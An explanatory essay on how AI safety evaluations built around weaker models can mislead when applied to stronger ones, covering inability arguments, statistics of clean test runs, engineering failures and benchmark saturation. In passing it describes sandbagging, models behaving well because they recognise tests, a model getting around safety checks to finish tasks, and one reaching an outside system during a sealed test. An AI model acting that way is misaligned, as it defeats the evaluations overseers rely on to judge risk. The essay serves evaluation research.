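# Can safety procedures calibrated on weak AI models mislead when applied to strong ones?

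## What are these safety procedures, and how could they mislead?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, test each new one before release. Staff and outside specialists try to find out what the model could help a malicious person do, such as make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it tends to deceive people or ignore instructions. The company then decides whether to release the model and with what protections.

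Many of these tests date from when no model did well on them. Models have improved a great deal since, so a procedure that gave the right answer about an earlier model may give a wrong one about its successor. Here, a weak model is one no more capable than those the procedure's designers had in mind, and a strong model is one clearly more capable than those. So the same model can be strong for a test from 2023 and weak for a test from last month.

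Most of the testing takes place under a safety framework, a developer's published policy that links test results to safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. The frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

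### How a developer tests a model before release

Testing starts with a guess about how things could go wrong. Specialists in virology, for example, sketch who might attempt an attack, what steps it would take, and which of those steps an AI model could make easier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common scenarios were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. Nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Most thresholds are written descriptions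 like this one and contain no test score, so someone has to judge whether a model's results meet the description.

The next procedure is capability evaluation, which uses structured tests to measure what a model is able to do. Other evaluations test propensity, what a model is inclined to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the routine fairly fully. Testers evaluate several snapshots of the model taken during training. For some tests they use a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because they learn little about what a model knows about viruses if it refuses to answer. This is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, and poor elicitation makes a model look less able than it is.

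The tests differ a lot in cost and in what they can prove. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice from an industry body, describes three common designs:

- A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of questions) than a model already judged safe, the testers may need to go no further.
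- A bottleneck assessment looks for one skill that would-be attackers lack, such as guiding a beginner through laboratory work.
- A threat simulation has novices attempt a large part of an attack in safe conditions, some with the model and some without, and measures how far the model raises their success rate.

A bottleneck assessment often works as a rule-out test: experts choose a task because failing it shows that a model lacks some dangerous capability.

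Behaviour evaluations test what a model tends to do. Testers put the model in invented situations, often inside a test environment (a computer system meant to be sealed off from the outside world), and watch what it does when, for example, a user asks for something harmful. Anthropic largely compares a new model with its own earlier ones. In its automated audit, Mythos 5.1 misbehaved slightly more than Claude Opus 5 and less than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use and found it getting around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, apparently to finish the user's task.

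In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the model misbehave or hand over dangerous help. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count it as an advantage that red teamers, unlike a fixed benchmark, can adapt to the model they are testing. But the outcome depends on who is on the team, what access they have and which tools they use, so failing to find a problem does not rule one out. The ratings for Mythos 5.1 give some idea of how much results vary. On a scale from 0 to 4, biology experts gave the model's help a median rating of 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0.

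Someone must then compare this evidence with the thresholds. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just over the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. The company concluded that the model may have crossed its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which covers significant help for people with basic technical training. It judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold, which covers substituting for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, partly because the model had weak original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch.

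An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explained how such findings lead to a release decision. The company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they were above a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. Mythos 5.1 was released in two forms. The general public gets Fable 5.1, which is the same model with extra safeguards, and vetted organisations can apply for the less restricted version.

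The developer makes this decision itself. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's view of acceptable risk before release. Outside review can be limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

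A model passes this kind of safety check when the results show nothing alarming, meaning that it behaves well in a behaviour test or performs poorly in a test of dangerous capability.

### The argument from inability

Most early release decisions rested on the argument that a model is safe to release if it lacks dangerous capabilities. For example, a model that did badly on a biology quiz was very unlikely to help anyone build a bioweapon. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article that appears to date from early 2025, describes companies relying on this argument for a couple of years, mostly without stating it.

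Researchers at the British government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and the Centre for the Governance of AI set out a template for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* summarises the steps. The developer first breaks the total risk down into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. It keeps only the easiest ones, on the grounds that a model that can't do the easiest harmful act very likely can't do the harder ones. It then turns each scenario into proxy tasks. For cyberattacks these are capture-the-flag exercises, where the player must break into a practice system and retrieve something hidden there. Finally, the developer runs the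 tests and explains why they were good enough to bring out what the model can do.

The argument is that a model that cannot do the proxy task could not carry out the attack either. This assumes that any model capable of the attack could do the proxy task, and that failure reflects a lack of ability rather than clumsy elicitation or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model). Success at the proxy task does not prove that a model is dangerous, but it removes the reason for thinking it safe.

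This was a reasonable way to decide about the models of 2023 and 2024. They struggled with nearly all the tests of dangerous capability, and the margin was wide enough that somewhat better elicitation would probably not have changed many verdicts. The argument also required no trust in the model's intentions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes inability arguments as relatively well established, whereas developers had no settled methods for the alternatives, which were to show that control measures would contain a capable model or that such a model would reliably choose to do no harm.

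An example with invented numbers shows how much the reassurance from a failed test depends on the margin. Suppose there is a 1% chance before the test that a model has the dangerous capability, the test misses the capability 10% of the time, and a model without it always fails. If the model fails, the chance that it has the capability drops to about 0.1%. Now suppose a stronger model has a 50% chance of having the capability, and the test misses it 30% of the time because elicitation is harder or the model may be holding back. If this model fails, the chance that it has the capability is still about 23%.

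The AI Security Institute says, without giving numbers, that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the thresholds. Whether the tests capture the real danger, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging all start to matter close to a threshold. These questions are unlikely to change the conclusion when results are far below it.

The margin shrank. OpenAI found that o1-preview, a model of September 2024, could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats, so the company rated it "medium" risk. METR also cites OpenAI's later finding that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could no longer rule out such help. By November 2026, Anthropic's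 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) stated that the safeguards are what allow the company to offer Fable to all users.

Developers still use inability arguments, but for higher capability thresholds. Anthropic uses them to argue that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the higher weapons threshold and is not close to replacing the company's research staff. The tests behind those claims are harder than the old biology quizzes, but the argument has the same structure and the same weakness when a model is close to the threshold.

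### Calibration, and three ways to be misled

One meaning of "calibrated on weak models" concerns the test itself. A test gives better models better scores only within a certain range of ability. Above that range the test is saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. A set of tasks can also be too easy to show the limit of a model's ability. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

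The people who run the tests can also be calibrated on weak models. After a run of models that pass, staff expect the next one to pass and plan around that, sometimes explicitly. For example, Anthropic may omit expensive work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, on models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment. That seems sensible as long as the forecast is right, but the forecast draws on experience with earlier models. This problem is separate from having outdated tests. A developer can write harder tests and still assume the usual result, or stay alert while using a test that became too easy a year ago.

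There are three distinct ways for all this to mislead, and they call for different repairs.

A test can stop measuring what it used to measure. When the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation, Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as its targets. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a further problem for behaviour tests. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, its good behaviour is little evidence of what it will do elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use.

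People can also treat the fact that earlier models passed as evidence about a different model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses experience with earlier Claude models to argue that severe hidden misalignment (roughly, a model with harmful aims that nobody has noticed) is unlikely in the current ones. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". The record of earlier models is evidence about a new one, but its strength depends on how similar the new model is in the respects that matter.

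People can also stop looking hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a possible case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real outside system during a security test in January, but the company discovered this only in August, after an earlier search had missed the relevant transcripts. Habit is only one possible explanation. The test was supposed to run without internet access, so the testers may have had little reason to check. Once established, inattention becomes ritualized compliance or normalization of deviance. Ritualized compliance means carrying out a safety procedure in a way that cannot change anyone's mind or any decision. Normalization of deviance means gradually accepting warning signs as normal because nothing bad has followed them yet.

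Safety tests can give false reassurance or false alarms, and sometimes a single test can do both. One of Anthropic's older biology evaluations checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening at gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic says the automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would never yield a functioning virus. The first error makes the model look safer than it is, and the second makes it look more dangerous. The company intends to drop the test.

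Developers sometimes deliberately risk false alarms. Anthropic applies the protections for its lower weapons threshold even though it is not fully confident that its models have crossed it, and the filters on Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests because their safety margin is deliberately wide. Crossing a threshold also does not always mean that the danger has arrived. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. An early warning must come before the danger to be useful, so some warnings will come when little is wrong. This may create a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to later warnings because earlier ones proved false.

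## How much does a record of passes say about the next, stronger model?

A record of passes can support a conclusion about the model that passed, and the strength of that conclusion depends mostly on the number of tests. The record may also support a conclusion about the next model, but only if there is also some reason to think the two models are alike. More tests of the old model don't provide that reason.

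### What a clean run shows about the model that had it

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p each time it gets a certain kind of request, regardless of what it did on earlier requests. The probability that it gets through n requests without misbehaving is (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 300 requests, a model that misbehaves once in a hundred has about a 5% chance of a clean run. The chance is 74% for a model that misbehaves once in a thousand, and 99.97% for one that misbehaves once in a million.

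Testers have the opposite problem, since they see a clean run of n tests and want to know the failure rate p. By convention, they reject any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure, provided they had operated on more than 30 patients.

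After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1% (0.99% without the approximation). This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance would also depend on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. The bound isn't an estimate of the rate either. The model may never fail, or it may fail slightly less than 1% of the time, and 300 trials are too few to tell which.

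Once people are using a model, the expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends this calculation for turning test results into operational risk. If a model gets a million relevant requests a day, a failure rate of 1% means 10,000 failures a day, and a rate of one in a million means about one. Getting the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a million would take roughly three million trials without a failure.

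Real test sets are much smaller than that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical ones at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Testers also often draw only one answer per prompt, but a model that refuses a dangerous request nine hundred times may comply on the next attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling produced harmful answers to significantly more of the prompts than sampling once did.

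Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test query draws out the bad behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, and then extrapolate how large the highest probabilities will get as the number of queries grows. Using 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of their misuse forecasts. This gets much more information from a small test than counting failures does. But the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and it forecasts only how the same model will behave over more queries, not how a different model will behave. Very rare behaviours are also hard to measure directly. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), even OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how common a behaviour is under realistic prompts, loses resolution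 when the behaviour is rare enough.

### How far a clean run should shift belief

A test can be judged by whether it rules out a given failure rate, or by how much its result should change the mind of someone deciding whether a model is safe enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how many trials it takes to change that person's mind.

The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under H₁, elevated risk, the model produces harmful output in a fraction p of trials. Under H₀, acceptable risk, it does so in a smaller fraction, rp, where r is a number between 0 and 1. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, so the acceptable model fails half as often. The probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ under H₁ and (1 − rp)ⁿ under H₀. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

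Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds of elevated risk before the test by Λ gives the odds after it. If Λ is 1, the test has changed nothing. If Λ is 0.5, it has halved the odds. The evaluator picks a threshold τ (tau), the value that Λ must fall to before the clean run counts as informative. Solving for n gives the required number of trials:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)], or approximately −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

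With r = 0.5, the requirements are as follows.

| Failure rate under elevated risk (p) | Trials to halve the odds (τ = 0.5) | Trials to cut them tenfold (τ = 0.1) | Trials to cut them a hundredfold (τ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Each time the failure becomes ten times rarer, the test has to become ten times larger. Kaur's theorems give the minimum failure rate under H₁ at which clean trials can shift the odds by the required amount. This minimum, p_min, is about −ln τ / [N_max(1 − r)], where N_max is the largest number of trials the evaluator can run. If the rate is below p_min, even N_max clean trials will not be enough, however varied the prompts. With a limit of 100,000 trials and a requirement only to halve the odds, p_min is about 0.0014%, or one failure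 in 72,000.

Kaur derives τ from how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts at even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than needlessly delaying a safe one needs evidence that shifts the odds a hundredfold. For a 1% failure rate, that takes 915 trials, a routine number, but for 0.01% it takes 92,097.

Setting r = 0.5 makes the two hypotheses fairly hard to tell apart. Comparing the risky model with one that never fails (r = 0) would halve the number of passes needed, but the conclusion would be the same. The results also show that ordinary testing is clearly useful for common failures, and Kaur is arguing partly against people who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless. A clean run on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, cuts the odds of elevated risk about fourteenfold when the rate in question is 1%. When the rate is 0.1%,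 the same clean run only multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is very weak evidence.

The theorems assume that the trials are roughly independent and that the rule for scoring an answer as harmful stays fixed. The first assumption often fails, because people write test prompts in families of paraphrases. If 300 prompts come in groups of 25 and the answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 88 independent trials under Kaur's approximate correction. A clean test also places no limit on the failure rate in use unless there is some link between the test prompts and the prompts the model gets in use, because all the failures could come from kinds of prompts that the test left out. Kaur found that benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those queries were a sample of ordinary use, so the comparison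 doesn't show how well the benchmarks match real attacks.

Skilled red teamers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. The strength of their evidence depends on the gap between q₁, the chance that their procedure draws out harm if the model is dangerous, and q₀, the chance that it does so if the model is acceptable. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 that finds nothing cuts the odds of danger ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that at a failure rate of 0.1%. If the campaign draws out harm 90% of the time from dangerous and acceptable models alike, finding nothing is no evidence either way.

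The team can only learn q₁ by trying its procedure on a model known to have the capability. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. q₁ may also be different for a stronger model. A campaign that reliably exposed a dangerous model two years ago may not expose one today, especially if the newer model detects that it is being tested.

### Two explanations for the same pass

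To predict what a stronger successor will do, we should consider why the old model passed as well as how often it failed.

Suppose testers leave a flaw in a practice computer system and see whether a model exploits it to get around a restriction. The model passes a trial if it doesn't. An older model passes all 300 trials. Perhaps it is well disposed and would leave the flaw alone even if it knew how to use it. Or perhaps it is unable: it would happily use the flaw but can't work out how. Take the two explanations as equally likely at the start. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

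A well-disposed model might still slip up, say once in 100,000 trials. An unable one might stumble on a working exploit twice in 100,000. The chance of 300 clean trials is then 99.7% for the well-disposed model and 99.4% for the unable one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is well disposed, given the clean run, is

(0.5 × 0.997) / (0.5 × 0.997 + 0.5 × 0.994)

which is about 50.1%. The test has moved the probability by a tenth of a percentage point. If ten earlier models all had clean runs like this, and one explanation covered all ten, the 3,000 trials together would still only raise it to about 51%.

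Suppose the successor is able to exploit the flaw. If the old models passed because they were well disposed and the successor inherits that disposition (whether this happens in practice is a separate question), it fails about once in 100,000 trials. If the old models were merely unable to exploit the flaw, the successor exploits it in, say, 5% of trials. Since the two explanations are still almost equally likely, the chance that the successor fails its first trial is about 2.5%. This is 25 times the upper bound of 0.1% that the rule of three gives for the old models, based on their 3,000 passes.

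Fifty clean trials of the successor itself would be much stronger evidence than the 3,000 trials of its predecessors. A model that exploits the flaw 5% of the time has only a 7.7% chance of passing all 50, so a clean record would raise the probability of good disposition to about 93%. This assumes that the successor behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. If it recognises the test and holds back, both explanations again predict a pass, and the 50 trials provide as little evidence as the earlier 3,000.

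Kaur also argues that a test run with no failures, however many trials it includes, barely changes the odds that a model can produce some rare harmful output, but one reproduced failure can nearly prove that it can.

One reasonable objection is that the example counts only successful exploits, when testers can also read the logs and count attempts. A weak model that tries to get round a restriction and fails has still shown its inclination. If a model with the inclination but not the skill would try in 5% of trials, 300 trials with no attempts would almost rule out lack of skill as the reason the model passed. So tests of weak models can be informative about disposition, and it's worth scoring them this way. But counting attempts only helps with misbehaviour that a weak model can think of, because a model that never notices a flaw won't try to exploit it.

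Developers therefore learned almost nothing about their models' intentions from the passes behind an argument from inability, so it would be a mistake to count those passes later as evidence of good character.

### What "no worse than the old one" buys

People who assess safety-critical software have a version of the same problem. For example, a nuclear plant might replace the software that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. The old software has worked well for years, and the new software is supposed to be better. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask how much of the old software's record the assessor can use to judge the new software.

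The measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails when called on to act. The assessor states a confidence c that the new system, B, has a probability of failure no higher than that of the old system, A, along with whatever the evidence supports about A. Many detailed beliefs fit these statements. The method uses the ones that give B the highest expected probability of failure, so the result is a ceiling on that expected value.

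In the simplest case, the assessor knows that A fails on exactly one in 1,000 demands. If c = 1, the ceiling for B is also one in 1,000. If c = 0.9, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.999, or about 10%. A 10% doubt that B is no worse than A raises the ceiling about a hundredfold, because the method allows for B failing on every demand if it is worse. Littlewood and colleagues agree that this is extremely conservative. Still, it shows that knowing B is probably no worse than A rules out little without other evidence.

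Clean tests of B lower the ceiling quickly at first. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that A fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that B is no worse than A. Before any tests of B, the ceiling is about 11%. Ten clean tests bring it to 0.5%, and 1,000 bring it to 0.104%. Even unlimited clean tests would not take it below 0.1%, the bound the assessor gave for A, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow both A and B to be exactly at that limit. To get lower, the assessor has to say more about how good A might be, for example by giving some probability that A has no faults at all.

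With a full probability distribution for A, the paper can show roughly how c affects the number of tests B needs. With c = 0.9, 100,000 clean tests of B support a claim of about 1.1 failures in 10,000 demands, while a standard calculation that ignores A requires only 40,394. With c = 1, the same 100,000 tests support a claim of about 2.6 failures in 100,000, for which the standard calculation requires about 175,000. Even complete certainty that B is no worse than A therefore saves less than half the testing, though the comparison is loose because the standard figure is a 99% confidence bound and the paper's is an expected value.

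According to the paper, an assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A will be too optimistic if they use their beliefs about A as the starting point for B and then update as B passes tests. This method looks cautious, but it can understate the expected failure rate. In one example, A's expected failure rate is about one in 1,000 and B passes 10,000 tests. The method gives B an expected failure rate of about 0.8 in 10,000, while the worst case consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs is about 1.4 in 10,000.

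This is because clean tests rule out a terrible system much faster than a mediocre one. If A was terrible, B, being better, might be mediocre, and could pass the tests but still be bad enough to matter later. The shortcut treats B as terrible in those cases, so the tests seem to rule them out when they haven't.

For AI models, the hard part is justifying the confidence c. Littlewood and colleagues suggest basing it on sources such as a record of successful bug fixes, or a design that adds extra safety checks to the old system. They also assume that the new system does the same job in the same surroundings, whereas a stronger model usually gets harder tasks and more access than its predecessor. In a relative assessment, the confidence comes from the new model's lower scores. A stronger model scores higher, so the confidence would have to come from other evidence, such as evidence that training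 has improved. Even for conventional software, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on c.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much old evidence counts when only a system's surroundings change. In its example, a self-driving car has driven safely through the winter and now has to drive in the same city in summer, with the same software. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. Under these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count as much as about 120 clean summer ones, and additional winter driving counts for less and less. The paper leaves changes to the system itself for future work, and a new AI model is a change of that kind.

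### Two cases of leaving the tested range

The Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had carried this software over almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The routine that aligned the system before launch kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, which Ariane 4 needed in case of a late hold in the countdown. Engineers kept this feature on Ariane 5, which did not need it, so that the two rockets would have the same software.

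The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left this one unprotected because they believed it was physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number overflowed. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit, which ran identical software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection.

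Ariane 4's clean record was like the passes of a model that is unable to misbehave. The number could not reach the limit on Ariane 4's path, so no quantity of successful flights would have revealed the fault. Littlewood and colleagues cite the case as an example of wrongly believing that a new environment was no more demanding than the old one. The reviews missed the fault, partly because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The engineers also replaced the real unit with a software stand-in for the full system simulations, partly because they considered the unit already qualified. The Board thought there was "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit.

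Bridge designers have got into similar trouble gradually, rather than in a single step as with Ariane. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* summarises a 1977 study of 143 structural accidents by the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker. They highlighted a series of major bridge failures: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and several box girder bridges around 1970. In each case the designers had followed the accepted method of the time. Sibly and Walker blamed "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". A factor that had mattered little in the early, smaller bridges of a given type became decisive as the bridges grew, and by then engineers had forgotten the limits within which the method was valid.

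The Tacoma Narrows Bridge is the clearest example. Suspension bridges had failed in the wind as early as 1818, so designers in the mid-nineteenth century stiffened their decks with trusses and extra ties. This worked so well that wind stopped seeming like a threat, and later designers gradually left the stiffening out. The Tacoma Narrows deck weighed under 6,000 pounds per foot, against 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, and its span was more than twice as long relative to its width, and the wind shook it apart. Earlier warnings included movement in the deck of the Golden Gate Bridge and potentially destructive oscillations in the Thousand Islands Bridge.

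These cases show that extrapolating a successful design can fail, but not how often it does. Sibly was looking for such failures, since his doctoral thesis, as Henry Petroski recalls in American Scientist, was mainly about failures caused by extending existing procedures to new situations. This account includes no count of the designs that engineers scaled up without trouble. The evidence for the supposed 30-year pattern is even weaker. Sibly and Walker offered it only as a point for discussion, and the cable-stayed bridge collapse that some expected around 2000 did not happen.

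These engineering cases differ from AI in several ways. The Ariane engineers knew that the trajectory had changed, and the limit was in the code. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that a feasible ground test, with simulated signals matching the new flight path, would have exposed the fault. One run would have been enough, because the software did the same thing every time it got the same input. Nobody has a comparable list of the quantities that matter for a language model, and its answers vary from one sample to the next, so a single clean run at the right settings would prove little. Unlike a bridge, a model may also behave differently because it is being inspected.

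In other ways AI developers have it easier than bridge engineers. They can run thousands of trials on the actual successor before release, whereas nobody could test the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in a thousand storms before opening it to traffic. It is also less clear whether greater capability increases the risk. A longer, lighter deck is more exposed to the wind, but a more capable model may be better both at finding a way round a restriction and at understanding why the restriction is there.

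## What happens to capability tests and thresholds when models outgrow them?

A rule-out test gives a clear answer only when a model fails it. The test measures a basic skill that a dangerous capability requires, so a model that fails doesn't have the capability, but a model that passes may still lack it.

How much a pass reveals depends on how many models without the dangerous capability also pass. As an invented example, suppose every model with the capability passes, and testers start with a 20% suspicion that the new model has it. If only 5% of models without the capability pass, a pass raises the suspicion to 83%. If 90% of them pass, it rises to just 22%. The pass rate can increase this way without any change to the test, because models have become more capable in general. A failure would still rule out the dangerous capability, but strong models don't fail. Testers then know that the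 model can do the easy task, but can't tell whether it can also do the dangerous one.

When models outgrow a test, evaluators can replace it with a harder task. Models take longer to outgrow a task that is close to the real capability, but a capable model is also more likely to fail it for an irrelevant reason, such as a broken tool or a badly worded instruction. Failing a week-long research project is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability being tested than failing a quiz. Hard tasks also take a lot of time and money to build and grade.

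Models are outgrowing tests quickly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks that major developers cite in their technical reports and found that nearly half were saturated, older ones more often. Benchmarks with secret questions were no less likely to be saturated, which suggests that leaked answers aren't the main cause. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones. Most of the 60 measure general ability, so the proportion may differ for safety tests.

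Within a few months, Anthropic's hacking tests became too easy for its models and were replaced. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of them. Given 30 attempts at each challenge, the model solved nearly all 40 practice break-ins in Cybench, a public benchmark. Anthropic said it could no longer use its benchmarks to track progress. Two months later, it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of that model's hacking ability.

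By July, Anthropic was using harder tests. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores 16 steps towards a working attack. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits, Claude Opus 5 produced 99 and Claude Mythos 5 produced 132. A harder test can therefore make capability measurable again, at least in hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack worked.

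### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

The ability to do AI research is harder to test, and Anthropic ran out of useful tests for it before having good replacements. Under its policy at the time, the company had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning that it could do the whole job of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. Above this threshold, the policy required a set security standard and a written case explaining how the company had reduced the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals.

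Anthropic had estimated how long a skilled person would need to reach certain scores on each of the six tasks in one test suite. The table gives those scores, with the results for Opus 4.6 and for Opus 5, which came out in July.

| Task | Reference score (human effort) | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code for AI hardware | 300× (40 hours) | 190×, or 427× with an experimental scaffold | 449× |
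| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× (4–8 hours) | 34× | 69× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 (4 hours) | 21 | 31 |
| Improving a weaker model's results on a text-based task | 0.9 (8 hours) | 0.975 | not reported |
| Forecasting, hard version (error, so lower is better) | 5.3 (40 hours) | 5.86 | 5.68 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language (complex tests passed) | 90% (40 hours) | 66% | 81% |

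A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. Changing the scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's best result on the first task, so results from the standard setup had considerably understated the model's ability. Opus 4.6 also scored 0.612 on a second suite, built partly from scaled-down versions of Anthropic's research projects. Anthropic had set a cautious threshold of 0.6 for this suite, and only a score below it would have ruled the capability out. Opus 4.5 had already passed that threshold with a score of 0.604.

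Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests for a higher level of autonomy but narrowly failed one for a lower level, fixing an average of 21.2 out of 45 difficult software bugs against a threshold of 22.5. Taken literally, this result would rule out the lower capability. Using an easier test to rule out a higher capability only works if models that pass the harder tests also pass the easier one, and that didn't quite hold here.

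Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the threshold. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff instead. The survey asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

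Anthropic then contacted the five who had said yes, because several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that answer. All five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, so the final count was 0 out of 16.

The follow-up may well have cleared up real misunderstandings. But Anthropic describes going back only to people who said yes, which could only lower the count. The 50% cut-off is a bigger problem, because someone who put the chance at 40% would have answered no, and sixteen answers like that would be a poor reason to rule anything out. Anthropic also hadn't decided in advance how many yes answers would change its conclusion.

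Other evidence also suggested that the model fell short. Staff said it struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new and had trouble keeping track of large codebases. It also failed a significant number of real tasks that an entry-level human researcher would have found straightforward. These are good reasons to think the verdict was right, but it would have been much more secure if the model had failed a test. Anthropic called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model", described the position as a "gray zone", and expected models to cross the threshold in the near future.

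Anthropic (2026) said on its policy page that these assessments had become "more subjective than we would like", so it would write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The policy would have required the same report if Opus 4.6 had been judged above the threshold, and the required security was already in place. A wrong verdict on Opus 4.6 would therefore have changed little in practice.

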